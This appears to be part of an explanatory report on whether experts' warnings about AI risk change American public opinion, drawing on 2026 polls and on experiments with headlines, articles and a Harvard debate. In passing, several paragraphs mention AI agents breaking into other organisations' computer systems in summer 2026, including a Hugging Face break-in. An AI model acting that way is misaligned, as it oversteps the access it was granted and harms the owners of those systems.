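Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something other than the tone may explain the differences. Johanna also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. The main finding is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments, in which extinction headlines made participants see AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe.

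Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI.

Hou and colleagues tested for changes in belief with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. After reading the warnings, participants took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society (a factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, perhaps partly because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading. The data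 favoured no change in beliefs about whether AI will replace human work (a factor of seven).

The warnings made people think worse of AI in general but did not clearly convince them of the danger that most worries safety researchers. The questions about work covered topics such as whether AI will match doctors and teachers, but not unemployment. No published experiment appears to have tested how researchers' warnings about job loss affect the public's expectations.

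All these experiments probably overstate the effect of warnings in ordinary life, because few people read the news as carefully as the participants had to read. Hou and colleagues, for example, paid participants $16.50, tested them on what they had read, and excluded those who got too many answers wrong.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to the May 2023 statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed, and the team sorted their explanations into themes.

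| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other threats deserved higher priority. Many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war or said that climate change was more urgent, but some may still have thought AI dangerous. Only about 7% of the whole sample volunteered that AI would not cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats may provoke a backlash.

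People who answered "not yet" often treated the weakness of existing AI as reason enough not to worry. One of them could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities concludes that researchers may need to explain why preparation has to start early, as Hinton and Bengio argue. But some of these people may have changed their minds without hearing from any researcher, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in summer 2026.

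People do not always know why they hold an opinion, so the explanations may be partly reasons they thought of afterwards.

### September 2026 as a test

Americans heard more warnings about AI in September 2026 than participants did in any of these experiments, but there was no control group that heard none. The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a series of Reuters/Ipsos polls. In a four-day poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed coverage of AI companies' appeals to slow down, according to The Straits Times. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

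Chance alone could explain that rise. The September poll of 1,277 people put the share at 39%, and Reuters gave a margin of error of 3 points, so the true figure was probably between 36% and 42%.

The change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone because chance affects both. If the August poll was the same size, its margin was 2.6 points, and the margin on the change is √(2.7² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of nearly one point to a rise of almost seven. If opinion had not moved, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in eight. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a three-point change to exceed the margin.

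Even a real rise would not show that the warnings caused it. AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, data centres were disturbing nearby residents and pushing up electricity bills, and both parties were campaigning for the midterm elections. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so it may already have affected the August figure. The break-ins also prompted some of the warnings, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. The poll question was about calls from AI companies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of researchers in particular.

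A larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, included a question much closer to what researchers had warned about. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The superintelligence statement, the insiders' letter, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the break-ins all came between the two polls.

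The October poll covered 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two points, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *對AI疑慮升高？*. If the earlier poll was about as large, a rise of more than three points would probably have shown up. On another question in the same poll, the share of voters who thought the US government should not use AI to choose military targets did rise, from 49% to 57%.

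This is the best evidence that a year of warnings did not persuade many more people that AI might threaten humanity. But people who already agreed that AI "could" get out of control had no way to show that they had become more worried. The share who agreed may also have fallen and recovered between the polls, as concern about extinction did in YouGov's surveys after 2023.

An October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post suggests that events affect public opinion more than predictions do. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Hacking, the risk most often rated high, had already happened. Without an earlier poll that asked the same questions, though, nobody can tell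 how much the summer's break-ins contributed to that concern.

### Who delivers the warning

Many of the September warnings came from people at AI companies, whose leaders most Americans distrust. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in those leaders, 29% had little, and 3% had a lot.

No poll appears to have asked the same question about independent scientists, so the size of the gap is unknown. Americans probably trust independent scientists more, but AI researchers may not benefit fully from that trust, because Americans in the panel study described earlier viewed AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general. Georgiadis's participants, however, named scholarly articles as the source they would prefer for learning more about the danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even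 if that slowed development, which implies they want someone other than the companies to judge what is safe.

The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 study comes closest to testing whether the messenger matters. After an item from The Economist, 52% of participants added AI to their list of extinction causes or moved it up, compared with about 30% after either of two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants trusted The Economist to some degree, compared with 55% and 62% for Fox News. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more effect, and noted that several of the more effective items featured professors or well-known people.

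However, each group had only 50 people, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and the items also differed in length and content. On the other main measure, the Fox News video and The Economist each raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 8 points. A *Time* article by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was one of the two least effective items (4 points). Another *Time* article, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of stopping AI development, was the most effective (11 points).

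Readers of Georgiadis's study had the same difficulty explaining why the CNN clip about Hawking did so well. One thought Hawking's reputation as a genius was the reason. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN clip was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives everyone the same warning and attributes it at random to a professor, a chief executive or an employee who had resigned. Such an experiment would show whether resigning, as Coxon did, makes a warning more persuasive. Distrust of company leaders may help researchers who want regulation, because someone who suspects companies of exaggerating the danger can still want the government to supervise them.

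### When experts disagree in public

Researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI that anyone following the subject will hear confident people on both sides. None of the research on AI isolates how hearing both sides affects what people believe, but a few results suggest the effect is smaller than researchers might fear.

The most direct evidence is YouGov's 2023 experiment, in which adding critics' views to technology leaders' fears barely changed support for a six-month pause. Johanna's question about a pause also summarised the different opinions, and the fearful article still raised support. In both cases people saw a sentence or two of disagreement about a policy, much less than they would see in a long public dispute about whether the danger exists.

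The Harvard event, held in March 2026, was closer to a debate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average risk estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their average confidence also rose, even though they had heard objections.

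People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 in that group, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the objections, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to show that.

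The audience chose to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also co-wrote the paper. No second audience heard the talk without Kestin's objections, so nobody can say whether the objections reduced the effect.

Disagreement among politicians may matter more. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. In the October poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. In YouGov's figures, almost all of the rise in concern since 2023 is among liberals. If researchers' arguments alone were persuading people, concern would probably have risen among conservatives too.

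### Belief, priority and policy

| What the question measured | Answer (2026) | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | AI threatens American workers | 84% of voters | CNA |
| Belief | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of voters | CNA |
| Belief | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Salience | AI is one of the two most important issues | 6% of voters | The Argument, from Jain |
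| Policy | Companies should meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI | 86% | Quinnipiac University |
| Policy | Companies should slow or stop development | 77% | Quinnipiac University |
| Policy | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% | The Straits Times |

Far more people want slower development or stricter rules than see a high risk of extinction. If, in a single group of Americans, 33% saw a high risk that AI will end humanity and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 44% would want a slowdown or stop without seeing a high risk. Jobs, hacking and distrust of companies give them other reasons. Much of this support also predates the latest warnings, since most Americans backed a six-month pause in YouGov's April 2023 poll.

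Researchers know least about whether warnings make AI a higher priority for the public. Georgiadis's ranking compared AI only with other possible causes of human extinction, and none of these experiments seems to have measured whether a warning raised AI's rank among the issues that decide people's votes. The closest evidence comes from Johanna's experiment, in which people who read the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for information or start a conversation about AI's risks in the next six months. The effects were small, and people often don't do what they say they will.

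Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. A summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, adds that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as disruption to employment. This fits Rethink Priorities' finding that most objections were not outright disbelief. But the paper comes from people who work on campaigns and policy, and concern about jobs is already so common that messages may have less room to increase it.

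Warnings may also lose their effect when media coverage fades. Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI safety, found in a pilot study that 52% of participants became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading one three-minute article. Wilson also complains that major media mostly stopped covering extinction in the two years or so after the 2023 statement. Concern about extinction fell in YouGov's polls during the same period. This may be because people forget a warning unless something reminds them of it, though the decline could have other causes.

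### Fear and resignation

Some researchers worry that frightening people will make them give up. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, expressed this kind of resignation in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He expected self-driving trucks to take his job, mentioned *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

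The experiments give mixed evidence on whether warnings make people feel resigned. Johanna's fearful article made people more willing to read and talk about the subject and to support a pause. But participants in Hou and colleagues' study lost confidence in safety testing, one of the main remedies researchers propose. Johanna also found that people support regulation more when they expect it to work, so a warning that offers no remedy could weaken support for the rules it is meant to encourage. None of these studies measured anxiety or followed readers long enough to see whether alarm turned into resignation.

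Most Americans do not seem resigned so far. In the poll Theusch was interviewed for, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.
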